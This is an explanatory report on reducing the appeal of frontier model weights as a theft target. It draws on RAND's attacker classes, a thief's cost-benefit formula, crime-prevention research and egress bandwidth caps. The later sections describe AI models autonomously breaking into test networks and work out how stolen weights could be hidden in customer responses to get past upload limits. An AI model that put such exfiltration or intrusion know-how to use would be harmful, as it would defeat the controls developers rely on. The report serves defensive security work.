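# Reducing the attractiveness of frontier model weights as a theft target

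## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and what they weigh up

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result back into text. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of data, until the model predicts well. The trained weights are stored as a file. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen.

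A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and its weights file holds most of what the developer paid for. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's rules or monitoring. A developer can make the theft harder, as a lock does, which criminologists call target hardening. It can also make a successful theft worth less to the thief (reward reduction). Banks reduce the reward when they hide dye packs among their notes, because a robber who gets away with the money may be unable to spend it.

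### What a copy gives a thief, and what it lacks

The usual reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of the main expenses of AI development (computing power, training data and better algorithms). RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model from scratch would require all of those inputs, but someone who stole the weights would need little else.

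A thief needs enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. But a frontier model takes up terabytes, so running it at all requires a cluster of data-centre processors, which the thief can rent. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has noted that people can run openly released models on their own machines or on a cloud service, which limits anyone's ability to monitor the use. The same is true of a stolen model.

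The other is the architecture, the plan of the layers and how they connect. Without it, the weights are a long list of numbers with no instructions for using them. Keeping the architecture secret is a weak obstacle to a thief. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many employees need to know it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study for RAND, adds that access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

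Developers can't lock away the weights of a model they are selling, because the model only works when its weights are loaded into running processors. A service with millions of users needs many copies running at once, each spread over several processors, usually in more than one data centre. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations that other organizations run on their own premises. A forgotten or badly guarded extra copy in any of them lets an attacker avoid the security around the rest. RAND therefore recommends that developers gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, even at a fairly modest level of security.

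### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity" (OC), a single scale that combines people, time, money and existing infrastructure. Each class has a matching security level (SL), which RAND defines as the security needed to stop that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

| Class | Who it includes | People and time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
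|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers acting opportunistically | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
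| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are a slightly odd fit for the third row. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have the syndicate's million dollars or ten people, but already has access that the syndicate would have to work to get. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment.

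The budgets also overstate what one more attack costs a state. An intelligence service can reuse tools and infrastructure it already owns, and RAND warns that its marginal cost is much lower than the cost of building the capability. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The number of independent security layers required doubles with each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4 a developer must also build protections into hardware at the critical points rather than rely on software alone. RAND is more cautious about SL5 than SL3, saying that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessed passwords to bribery to armed break-in, and eight of these are probably out of reach for the first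 three classes of attacker but feasible for states. Stronger defences against one route do not make up for a gap in another.

All of this rests on expert judgment, mostly from 32 interviews, and the experts agreed much more about the lower security levels than the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are best read as informed opinion about what might work.

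Public information on the leading developers' security in 2026 is second-hand. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) places them below it. On either account, the companies can hope to keep out most criminals but can't count on keeping out a competent intelligence service. OpenAI has said that it scaled up testing of its security controls to suit its newest models' abilities.

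In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revises that view. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models, and holds that builders could make them now with proven technology. The trade-offs are limited connectivity, fixed software and tight physical access. RAND recommends the facilities for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, so the proposal changes little for a mass-market chatbot.

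### The public record of leaks

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model leaked permanently. Meta was sharing its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers, but in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced it, a copy began to circulate on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model appeared on a public model-sharing site, and the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was the company's. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and the leaked version reportedly carried a watermark.

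In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders, and the leak seems to have come through one of them rather than from a break-in. Neither model was the strongest in the world at the time. The two cases do show that leaks of this kind are permanent. NTIA describes BitTorrent, a common way of sharing large files, as designed to evade control by any one party, and a court order can't retrieve a file from thousands of strangers' computers.

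No developer appears to have confirmed a theft of frontier weights since then. The closest reported incident was a security test. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes how researchers at the firm Hacktron AI, using a rival company's model, reached OpenAI's private code, though not its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies also warned that September about large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and requires no break-in.

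The lack of public reports of theft is weak evidence that model weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the victim might also keep it secret for a while.

### The thief's calculation

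Put as simply as possible, a would-be thief compares what an attempt might bring with what it might cost:

net gain = qV - C - rL

Here q is the chance of getting a copy, V is what the copy is worth to the thief, and C is the cost of trying. The chance that someone identifies the thief is r, and L is the loss the thief then suffers, such as a prison term, a lost career or sanctions. The attempt is worthwhile for the thief when qV is larger than C + rL, or equivalently when q is larger than (C + rL) / V.

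Suppose, for illustration, that the copy is worth $100 million to the thief and the operation costs $10 million (the ceiling for RAND's fourth class). If the thief has a one in ten chance of being identified and would lose $20 million in that case, the expected penalty is $2 million. The thief then needs a better than 12% chance of success to expect a net gain.

V is the hardest term to pin down, and it helps to break it into three factors:

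V = s × A × T

The first, s, is the share of the model's function that the copy keeps. A complete file with the right architecture scores 1, and an encrypted file without its key scores 0. The second, A, is how much the copy's advantage over the best model the thief could otherwise use is worth per year. The third, T, is how many years that advantage lasts. The $100 million in the example comes from a full copy whose advantage is worth $200 million a year and lasts six months, until rivals match it.

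A is easy to overestimate, because it counts only what a frontier model is worth to thieves beyond their existing alternatives. They could already download a good open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) or pay for access to the frontier model. The difference varies enormously between thieves. A company that wants a coding assistant can rent one. But the public version will refuse to help a criminal group with break-ins, so the group's realistic alternative is an open-weight model and its A may be much larger.

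Multiplying the three factors is crude, because advantages fade gradually instead of vanishing on a particular date, and because s and A are not really independent. For example, a damaged copy that keeps nine tenths of the model's function is worth nothing if a free model does the job just as well.

The various protective measures act on different terms:

- Limits on outgoing data lower q and raise C, because the thief has to stay in the system longer, and a longer stay also raises r.
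- Compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person or system reaches only the part it needs, lowers q too. It also shortens the list of suspects afterwards.
- Splitting the weights between places lowers the chance of a full copy, and it lowers s for a thief who gets only one part.
- Encryption tied to approved hardware may leave the file as easy to copy as before, while pushing s towards zero.
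- Watermarks and fingerprints, which let an owner match a suspect model to its source, act on r. They don't prevent anyone from copying anything.

A and T depend largely on factors other than server security, such as how good the free alternatives are and how soon the next model comes out.

The formula organizes the discussion but does not predict what anyone will do. Nobody, including thieves, has good figures for q or r, and an intelligence service does not value a model in dollars. The LLaMA leak fits the formula badly because whoever put the file on a public network made no evident money from it. We can stretch V to include a grudge or a belief that software should be free, but only after the fact, so doing this adds little predictive value.

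### The falling cost of intrusion

In 2026 the clearest change has been in C. Breaking into a company's network used to take skilled people weeks or months, and AI models now do much of that work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that they must break into unaided. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

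AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. It took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

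$168 is about a sixth of the $1,000 budget that RAND's table gives an amateur. RAND's classes are based on the assumption that money, time and skill rise together, so that someone with $1,000 and a few days can only do amateurish things, but this assumption is starting to fail.

It has not failed completely, and the test favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the simulated network, whereas a real developer has people looking at alerts. Results elsewhere are also more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, records success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. A well-defended AI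 company is presumably closer to the hard end of that scale.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results are closer to what someone with a stolen copy could do than to what an ordinary customer can do with the public version, since a thief has time to work on removing the safeguards. One theft of a frontier model could therefore lower C for the next. Thieves may also be able to use open-weight models instead of stolen ones. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. If that lag held, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would be free to download by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight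 models will repeat the latest jumps.

Cheaper intrusion changes q as well as C, but it is hard to predict whether q rises or falls. An attacker who pays $168 per attempt can make many attempts. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, because failures alert the defender. The defender can also run the same models against its own network and fix the weaknesses they find. The Hacktron test was an exercise of this kind. Some parts of stealing weights also depend little on hacking skill. Bribing an employee costs as much as it did before, and the attacker still has to get terabytes of data out of the building.

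Even so, as C shrinks, the thief needs a smaller chance of success to justify the attempt. In the earlier example, the thief needed a 12% chance. If the cost of the operation falls from $10 million to $100,000, 2.1% is enough. Nearly all of the thief's remaining expected cost is the penalty, so doubling the cost of intrusion to $200,000 raises the threshold only to 2.2%. Doubling the chance of identification raises it to 4.1%, and halving the value of the copy raises it to 4.2%. Hardening still matters because it can keep q below the threshold. But the expense of an attack deters much less, so deterrence has to depend more on lowering V and raising r.

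How much r deters theft depends on who is stealing. An employee with a career to lose, or a company that sells products in countries with working courts, has a large L and should care about being identified. A foreign intelligence service has a small L, since its officers rarely face trial and governments routinely deny such operations. With rL near zero and C at $100,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would justify the attempt in the example. A developer can deter that kind of thief only by lowering q or V, and RAND's experts could not agree on whether anything lowers q very far against the most capable states.

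## What crime research found about harder targets and smaller rewards

Too few thefts of model weights are known to measure what deters them. The nearest evidence comes from thefts of cars, cash, clothes and phones, which are common enough to measure. Criminologists have studied for about fifty years how theft rates change when locks improve or stolen goods become less useful, and some of their results are strong.

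### Situational crime prevention

Most of this research belongs to situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the places and objects involved instead of the people who commit it. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) restricts the term to measures that target one specific kind of crime, make lasting changes to the immediate surroundings, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. This definition includes steering locks but not youth clubs or longer prison sentences.

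The approach grew out of British government research on young offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. The researchers found that whether residents ran away from a hostel or training school depended more on how it was run than on the residents' personalities or backgrounds. They reasoned that if opportunity mattered that much inside an institution, it might also matter for ordinary crime.

Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish supplied a theory, the rational-choice perspective, which assumes that offenders act for a purpose and take some account of the effort, the risk and the likely reward. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes this as a very weak version of rational choice, because it requires neither careful planning nor an interest in money. An offender can decide in seconds, on bad information, for a thrill. Offenders also differ in how much they want the proceeds,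 so a little more effort or a slightly smaller reward deters those for whom the crime was barely worth committing.

Clarke is wary of economists' versions of the theory, which express the choice as an equation, because they mostly leave out rewards that have no cash price and often need data that nobody has. Both complaints apply to the formula qV - C - rL. Clarke also reports from interviews that offenders pay much closer attention to their immediate chances of getting caught than to the punishment that might follow. Doubling r would therefore probably deter real burglars more than doubling L, although the two have the same effect in the formula.

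Cornish and Clarke sorted the known measures into 25 techniques in five families. Increasing the effort, through locks and entry controls, raises C and lowers q. Increasing the risks, through guards, alarms and street lighting, raises r. Reducing the rewards lowers V. The other two families have no term in the formula. Reducing provocations means removing things that anger or tempt people, such as a disorderly queue. Removing excuses means making a rule hard to ignore, as a sign about shoplifting does. Neither will deter a spy, but both could influence employees, such as a researcher who feels cheated or one who takes a copy home because nobody said not to.

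Measures against neighbourhood crime mostly try to increase the effort and risk of offending, according to the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022). Reducing the rewards is less common, but there are five techniques for doing it. The physical examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and the counterparts for model weights are approximate.

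| Technique | Physical example | Closest counterpart for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Conceal targets | Unmarked bullion trucks | File and server names that don't show where the newest model is |
| Remove targets | Pre-paid cards for pay phones, which leave no coins to steal | Deleting surplus copies and keeping weights off laptops and customers' machines |
| Identify property | Cattle brands | Watermarks and fingerprints |
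| Disrupt markets | Checks on pawn shops | Model-sharing sites and cloud companies that refuse to host a stolen model |
| Deny benefits | Ink tags on clothing | Encryption that makes the file useless without a key |

Concealment looks like the weakest of these for weights, because a developer's own staff know where the models are and a file of several terabytes is hard to disguise. Removal is more promising, and it needn't be complete. Clarke retells a story from the California Gold Rush in which robbers kept attacking a mine's stagecoaches. The mine began casting its silver into 400-pound cubes, which were just as valuable but too heavy to carry off on horseback. Robbers would have needed a wagon to take them. A frontier model's size gives it a little of the same protection.

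Cornish also broke crimes down into "scripts", the steps an offender must complete in order. His script for joyriding runs from gathering tools and entering a car park to driving out of it, and failure at any step ends the crime. A script for stealing weights would include getting into the network, reaching the file, moving it out, finding the architecture and enough processors, and running the model. Target hardening acts on the early steps, while denying the benefits acts on the last one, after the thief has done the work of all the others.

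### Steering locks and immobilisers

West Germany was the first country to make anti-theft devices compulsory in vehicles. The rule applied to new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles from July 1961, and to those already on the road by the end of June 1962. Manufacturers chose the steering column lock, which stops anyone from steering without the key. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that vehicle thefts nationally were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. (An earlier study had put the fall in car theft at 63%, but it included motorcycles only in its 1960 figure.) The number of thefts had returned to its old level by 1970, but there were many more vehicles by then. Thefts per vehicle fell for six years and then levelled off.

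Germany had no comparison group, so other causes could have contributed. But over the following decades, thefts from inside cars grew enormously while thefts of the cars themselves stayed low, which a general rise in honesty would not easily explain.

Britain introduced the same locks more slowly. Under a voluntary agreement, manufacturers put them in all new cars from January 1971 and left existing cars alone. *Situational measures and mechanisms* gives the London figures for 1969 and 1973:

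| Cars taken in London | 1969 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars | 192 | 47 |
| Older cars | 725 | 871 |
| All cars | 917 | 918 |

The locks seem to have protected the cars that had them, but London as a whole had one more theft than before. Webb adds that the risk to cars without locks nearly doubled. The benefit came later, as old cars were scrapped. The Home Office's *Reducing criminal opportunity* credits steering locks with curbing a rise in thefts that had begun in the 1960s. A developer that secures its newest servers but leaves older copies of its weights on a research cluster is repeating Britain's approach of requiring locks only on new cars, whereas Germany required them on all cars.

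The evidence on electronic immobilisers is better. An immobiliser cuts the car's electrical circuits unless it receives the right code from the key, so a thief can't hot-wire the car. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses Dutch records of thefts and registrations for 24 car models between 1995 and 2008. Because the device became standard in different models in different years, the study can compare cars of the same model with and without it, while allowing for the car's age and the calendar year. The law applied by date of manufacture, regardless of how often a model was stolen, which makes this close to a natural experiment.

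In their model of the logarithm of the theft rate, the coefficient on having an immobiliser is -0.72. Since e^(-0.72) is 0.49, cars with the device had a theft rate about 51% lower than cars without it. The working paper's figure of 72% comes from reading the coefficient directly as a percentage, which exaggerates effects this large. Some of the difference in theft rates arose because thieves turned to older cars. Allowing for this shrinks the coefficient to -0.46, which means a theft rate about 37% lower. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a 40% reduction after displacement. It also calculates that preventing one theft takes 34 devices at €50 each, or €1,700. That is well below the working paper's estimates of what a car theft costs society, which start at about €5,000.

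Van Ours and Vollaard also split the result by price. Their coefficients imply that theft fell by about half for the two cheapest classes of car. For executive cars, which are the closer comparison to frontier weights, the fall was about 15%, too small to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that joyriders and people who want a lift home take cheap cars from the street, whereas professionals take expensive ones to sell.

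The largest measured effect comes from the United States, where General Motors began fitting immobilisers in 1986, starting with some of the models that thieves liked best. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) reports that thefts of those models fell by 78%, from 9.5 per 1,000 new cars in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95. Over the same period, the rate for similar models without the device went from 4.5 to 4.3. The protected cars ended at about half the rate of the comparison group, which is further than they would be expected to fall just because their rates had started unusually high.

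Farrell considers the Dutch estimate too low because many of the riskiest cars already had immobilisers before the study period began, and the sample left out sports and luxury cars. He credits immobilisers with the entire 80% fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020, whereas earlier Home Office work credited them with only about half of the British decline. The timing fits Farrell's account, but a comparison of one manufacturer's models can't rule out other causes over thirty years. The claim that immobilisers reduce theft substantially is much better supported. Farrell cites a review in which 15 of 16 studies found that they did, and *Engine Immobilizers (Australia)*, an entry in CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates them "Effective".

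### Exact fares, ink tags and locked phones

The evidence on reducing rewards is weaker. Most of it comes from before-and-after comparisons that have no control group like the matched car models that make the immobiliser studies convincing.

American bus drivers used to carry cash to make change, which made them easy to rob. In the late 1960s, bus companies began to require the exact fare, which passengers dropped into a safe on board. Clarke reports that robberies fell dramatically in New York and 18 other cities. This is an unusually clean example of reward reduction because drivers were as easy to threaten as before but no longer carried cash. Coincidence is also less likely because robberies fell in 19 cities, though a national trend could have affected them all.

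In other examples, the effect of removing the reward is harder to isolate. On one British public housing estate, burglars often broke in to empty coin-operated gas and electricity meters. A prevention project removed the meters and made several other changes, and burglaries fell from 526 in the year before the project to 132 three years later. Nobody can say how much of that drop was due to removing the meters.

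Ink tags are the closest physical equivalent of an encrypted file. A shop attaches one to a garment, and anyone who forces it off breaks a capsule and ruins the cloth. Clarke and DiLonardo evaluated the tags in 1996, and Clarke writes that they may work even better than electronic tags, which set off an alarm at the door. DiLonardo had found that electronic tags cut shoplifting by 35–75% in American stores. An alarm only helps if somebody responds to it, whereas ink spoils the garment even if nobody notices the theft. Weights that don't run without a key would likewise be useless to a thief who didn't have it, even if the theft went unnoticed. Both protections share a weakness, because the shop has to keep a tool for removing tags at the till, and the developer has to keep the key wherever the model runs.

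Car radios with security codes show how this kind of measure can go wrong. The radio won't work in another car until someone enters its code, and studies in Australia, Germany and the United States found lower theft rates for cars with these radios. But many owners never set their own code, which left the radio on a standard code that thieves knew. Thieves also couldn't always tell which radios had codes, so they kept stealing ones they couldn't use. Manufacturers fixed this second problem by adding a light that blinked continuously to show the radio was protected.

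A lower reward deters only thieves who know about it. To deter theft, a developer that encrypts its weights would have to say so publicly, and thieves would have to believe it. Encryption limits the harm even when it fails to deter, because a developer whose encrypted file is copied still has the original. The owner of a stolen coded radio, by contrast, loses the radio and a car window even if the thief gains nothing.

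In 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account. A thief can erase the phone but can't set it up again without the owner's password. By mid-2014, police in New York, London and San Francisco were recording fewer iPhone thefts.

The fall in iPhone thefts may have had other causes. Police forces were running campaigns against phone theft at the time, street robbery may have been falling anyway, and phones lose resale value as newer ones come out. Thefts of phones without such a lock offer a rough check, because better policing should have reduced those as well. In New York and San Francisco, thefts of Samsung phones rose while thefts of iPhones fell. This is evidence for the lock and against a general decline in street crime, but it also suggests that some thieves switched brands. Samsung was also selling more phones, which makes the comparison less reliable.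 Thieves can still sell a locked phone for parts or trick the owner into unlocking it, so the lock reduced s, the share of the function that the thief gets in the formula, but not to zero.

### Hot products and the CRAVED list

Thieves concentrate on a small number of products. According to Farrell's figures, they took almost 20 of every 1,000 new Pontiac Firebirds in the United States in 1985 and about 2 of every 1,000 new Hondas. Clarke called the products thieves favour "hot products" and in 1999 proposed that they share six traits (CRAVED): they are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. A smartphone without a lock has all six traits, including "disposable", which here means easy to sell on.

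Model weights are a stranger case:

| Trait | Model weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concealable | High | The original stays where it was, and the copy fits on ordinary drives |
| Removable | Low | Terabytes take time to move through a monitored connection |
| Available | Medium | Few companies have frontier weights, but each runs many copies |
| Valuable | High for a while | The value depends on the lead over models that are free to download |
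| Enjoyable | Low | Hardly anyone would run one for fun, though a leaker may enjoy the attention |
| Disposable | Low to medium | Buyers need a cluster and discretion, but the thief can sell the same file repeatedly |

These ratings are judgments and vary between models. LLaMA would rate higher than a current frontier model on "removable" and "available", because people could easily share it online and outside researchers already had copies.

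Adding the six ratings together would be a mistake. Clarke's list describes goods that thieves steal by the thousand, and it helps to predict which ones they will choose when many are within reach. It does not measure how hard somebody will try for one particular object. An intelligence service does not care whether weights are enjoyable or easy to sell, so their poor ratings on those two traits, the worst apart from size, don't protect them from it. Poor resale is a real drawback for a criminal gang, but a gang could instead demand money from the developer in return for not publishing the file. The threat would be effective only if the gang had a usable copy.

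### How far the findings carry over to weights

Most of the evidence concerns large numbers of small thefts by people who wanted a quick ride or something to sell. Halving the rate of car theft is a major success, but a developer has to worry about even one theft of its weights. Suppose 20 groups try to steal them in a year, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Halving each group's chance to 2.5% only lowers that to 40%, and the other groups' failures hardly matter if the successful group publishes the weights.

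The number of possible offenders also matters. A city has thousands of people who might steal a car, with varied motives, so a small increase in effort will deter some of them. Only a handful of states can run the most demanding operations in RAND's classification. If all of them consider a frontier model worth far more than the money and effort needed to try to steal it, a modest increase in difficulty could deter none of them. The percentages from car studies therefore shouldn't be applied to states, even if the reasoning behind them holds.

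Some of the techniques also don't work against a state that wants a model for its own use. Pawn shop checks work against thieves who need a buyer, and cattle brands work against thieves who have to show the animals to somebody. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model inside a closed facility does neither. But it does need the model to work, just as the shoplifter with the stained shirt needed the shirt to be wearable. Denying the benefits is therefore the reward-reducing technique that still works against thieves who keep what they take. Removing surplus copies still works too, although strictly it makes the weights harder to reach and doesn't change the value of a successful theft.

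Clarke argues that even determined offenders take some account of risk and difficulty, in reply to the criticism that situational prevention only works on amateurs. The rational-choice perspective was never limited to amateurs. He cites protective screens at London post office counters, which cut robberies by an estimated 40% in the 1980s, and airport screening. After most major airports began screening passengers and baggage in the early 1970s, aircraft hijackings fell from about 70 a year to about 15. Hijackers were not casual offenders, and many had motives unrelated to resale. Clarke says that screening contributed to the fall, so there may have been other causes.

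The record with professional thieves is more mixed. In Britain, a growing share of stolen cars were never recovered. Webb takes this as a sign that steering locks stopped joyriders better than people stealing for profit or to claim the insurance. The review that Farrell cites found that, in most cases, immobilisers reduced temporary thefts more than permanent ones. Marking car parts, a measure aimed at professionals, had little effect. This evidence suggests that professionals respond to obstacles, but less than amateurs do, and that some find a way round them.

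Van Ours and Vollaard report that Dutch thieves needed about ten years to learn how to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Until then, they had to steal the key or tow the car away. A delay that long would be more than enough for model weights, because a model's advantage may last only months. But the same safeguard usually protects every later model as well, and Van Ours and Vollaard warn that a uniform device lets thieves focus their efforts on a single hurdle. In the 2020s, a security flaw in Hyundai and Kia cars led to a spike in thefts of both makes, and the companies had to send out a software update. A flaw in a chip that several AI developers relied on could expose all of them at once, and attackers who use AI models to search for flaws may find one in less than ten years.

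The findings probably transfer best to insiders, who are ordinary people with jobs to lose. At an electronics retailer in New Jersey, security staff began counting the most frequently stolen items, such as video recorders, every day. Employee thefts of those items fell by 80–100%. A developer can similarly log every access to its weights and have someone read the logs. This would be less effective against an employee who intends to leave the country with the file.

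No comparable study exists for intelligence services. In one respect the theory suits them better than it suits car thieves, because an agency has planners, budgets and time to compare its options, and a joyrider may have none of these. An agency would have little reason to steal a copy it knew it could never run, but it might not be sure of that. The thieves who kept taking coded radios were guessing, and a state can gamble more deliberately by copying the encrypted file while it has the chance, storing it, and looking for the key later through bribery or another intrusion. The easier the intrusion, the more sensible that gamble becomes. The gamble is worth less the longer the key takes to find, because a state that gets the key after a year has a year-old model and may by then be able to download one as good for free.

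## File size and limits on outgoing data

The mine in the Gold Rush story protected its silver by making it too heavy to carry off, and file size can help protect model weights in a similar way. Weights are already large for stolen data. A model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 3.6 terabytes. If nobody can carry a drive out of the data centre, a thief has to send the file out through the network connection, and the developer decides how much data that connection can carry.

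In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping the data that leaves a developer's inference servers, the machines that run the finished model, at close to what customers' traffic needs. (Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of the owner's systems.) Even an attacker who had taken over every server behind the cap would still have to get terabytes of weights through it. The idea, which Greenblatt does not claim to have invented, is attractive because counting the data on a few cables is much simpler than keeping every intruder out.

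A thief can still succeed under a cap on outgoing data, but only slowly, which gives the developer time to notice. The delay also reduces the reward. In the earlier example of the thief's calculation, the stolen model's advantage lasted six months, so a copy that took six months to remove would be worthless by then.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", meaning limits on outgoing data, among more than 100 security measures aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state thieves. It gave no figure for the limits, but expected them eventually to be low enough that removing the weights undetected would be very difficult. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes a control, *Prevent Exfiltration*, that calls for hardware that cannot send data faster than a set rate, so that the limit holds even when nobody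 detects the attack. This control depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that customers and staff need. Otherwise, the developer needs some other protection.

### How much data customers need

A popular model may not meet this condition. Greenblatt argues that a developer who expected its best model to generate far more text than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training. He concludes that a top model's total output over its lifetime probably won't exceed the model's size by more than a few orders of magnitude, and might be about the same. That range is wide, and the argument is weaker for cheaper models, which developers design for heavy use.

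His worked example is a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people, a total of 8 × 10^14 tokens. If each token takes up 0.1 bits, the books total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. At one bit per token, they would total 100 terabytes, the same size as the model.

To compress the text that much, the developer keeps a copy of a weaker model, whose theft wouldn't matter much, on both sides of the cap. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so only the information needed to correct its predictions has to cross. A small experiment reported with the proposal compressed text to less than one bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures.

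In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) shrank real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their size without losing anything, or between one and two bits per token. Having the model rewrite its answers succinctly brought maths and coding solutions down to 3–4%. They also tested a method that sends no text, in which a small model asked a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then wrote the answer itself. Among problems that only the stronger models could solve, this recovered 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the large model could see the correct answer when it replied. The small model also did nearly as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions.

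Existing traffic is far larger than the compressed text would be. Chatbots usually stream their answers about one token at a time, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that the formatting around each token takes about 200 bytes. That is 1,600 bits, roughly a thousand times what the compressed text needs. A developer who wants a tight cap on outgoing data therefore has to add the formatting after the cap is applied.

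### How long a theft would take

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) expresses the argument as a formula. It assumes a thief who has taken over an inference server but has no physical access to it, and who must hide pieces of the weight file in replies to customer accounts the thief controls.

days needed = compressed size / hidden outflow per day

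chance of success = (1 - p)^days

Here p is the chance that the developer detects the theft on any given day. The file is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, the 3.6 terabytes mentioned above, which is their assumption for a model like GPT-4. The service has 100 million daily users, and the thief controls 200,000 of the accounts. Each receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, a tenth of which can carry hidden data. That gives 4.8 × 10^9 hidden bits a day. With p at 0.001, the formula gives these results:

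| What an average user receives each day | Full file | File at 1/32 of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.25% chance | 188 days, 83% chance |
| The same plus one image | 118 days, 89% chance | 3.7 days, 99.6% chance |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days, 99.4% chance | 4.4 hours, over 99.9% chance |

One image contains 50 times as many bits as ten pages of text, so a service that sends images needs a higher limit on outgoing data, which would let a thief take the weights out faster. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and voice, so that the limit on the language model's servers only has to allow for text.

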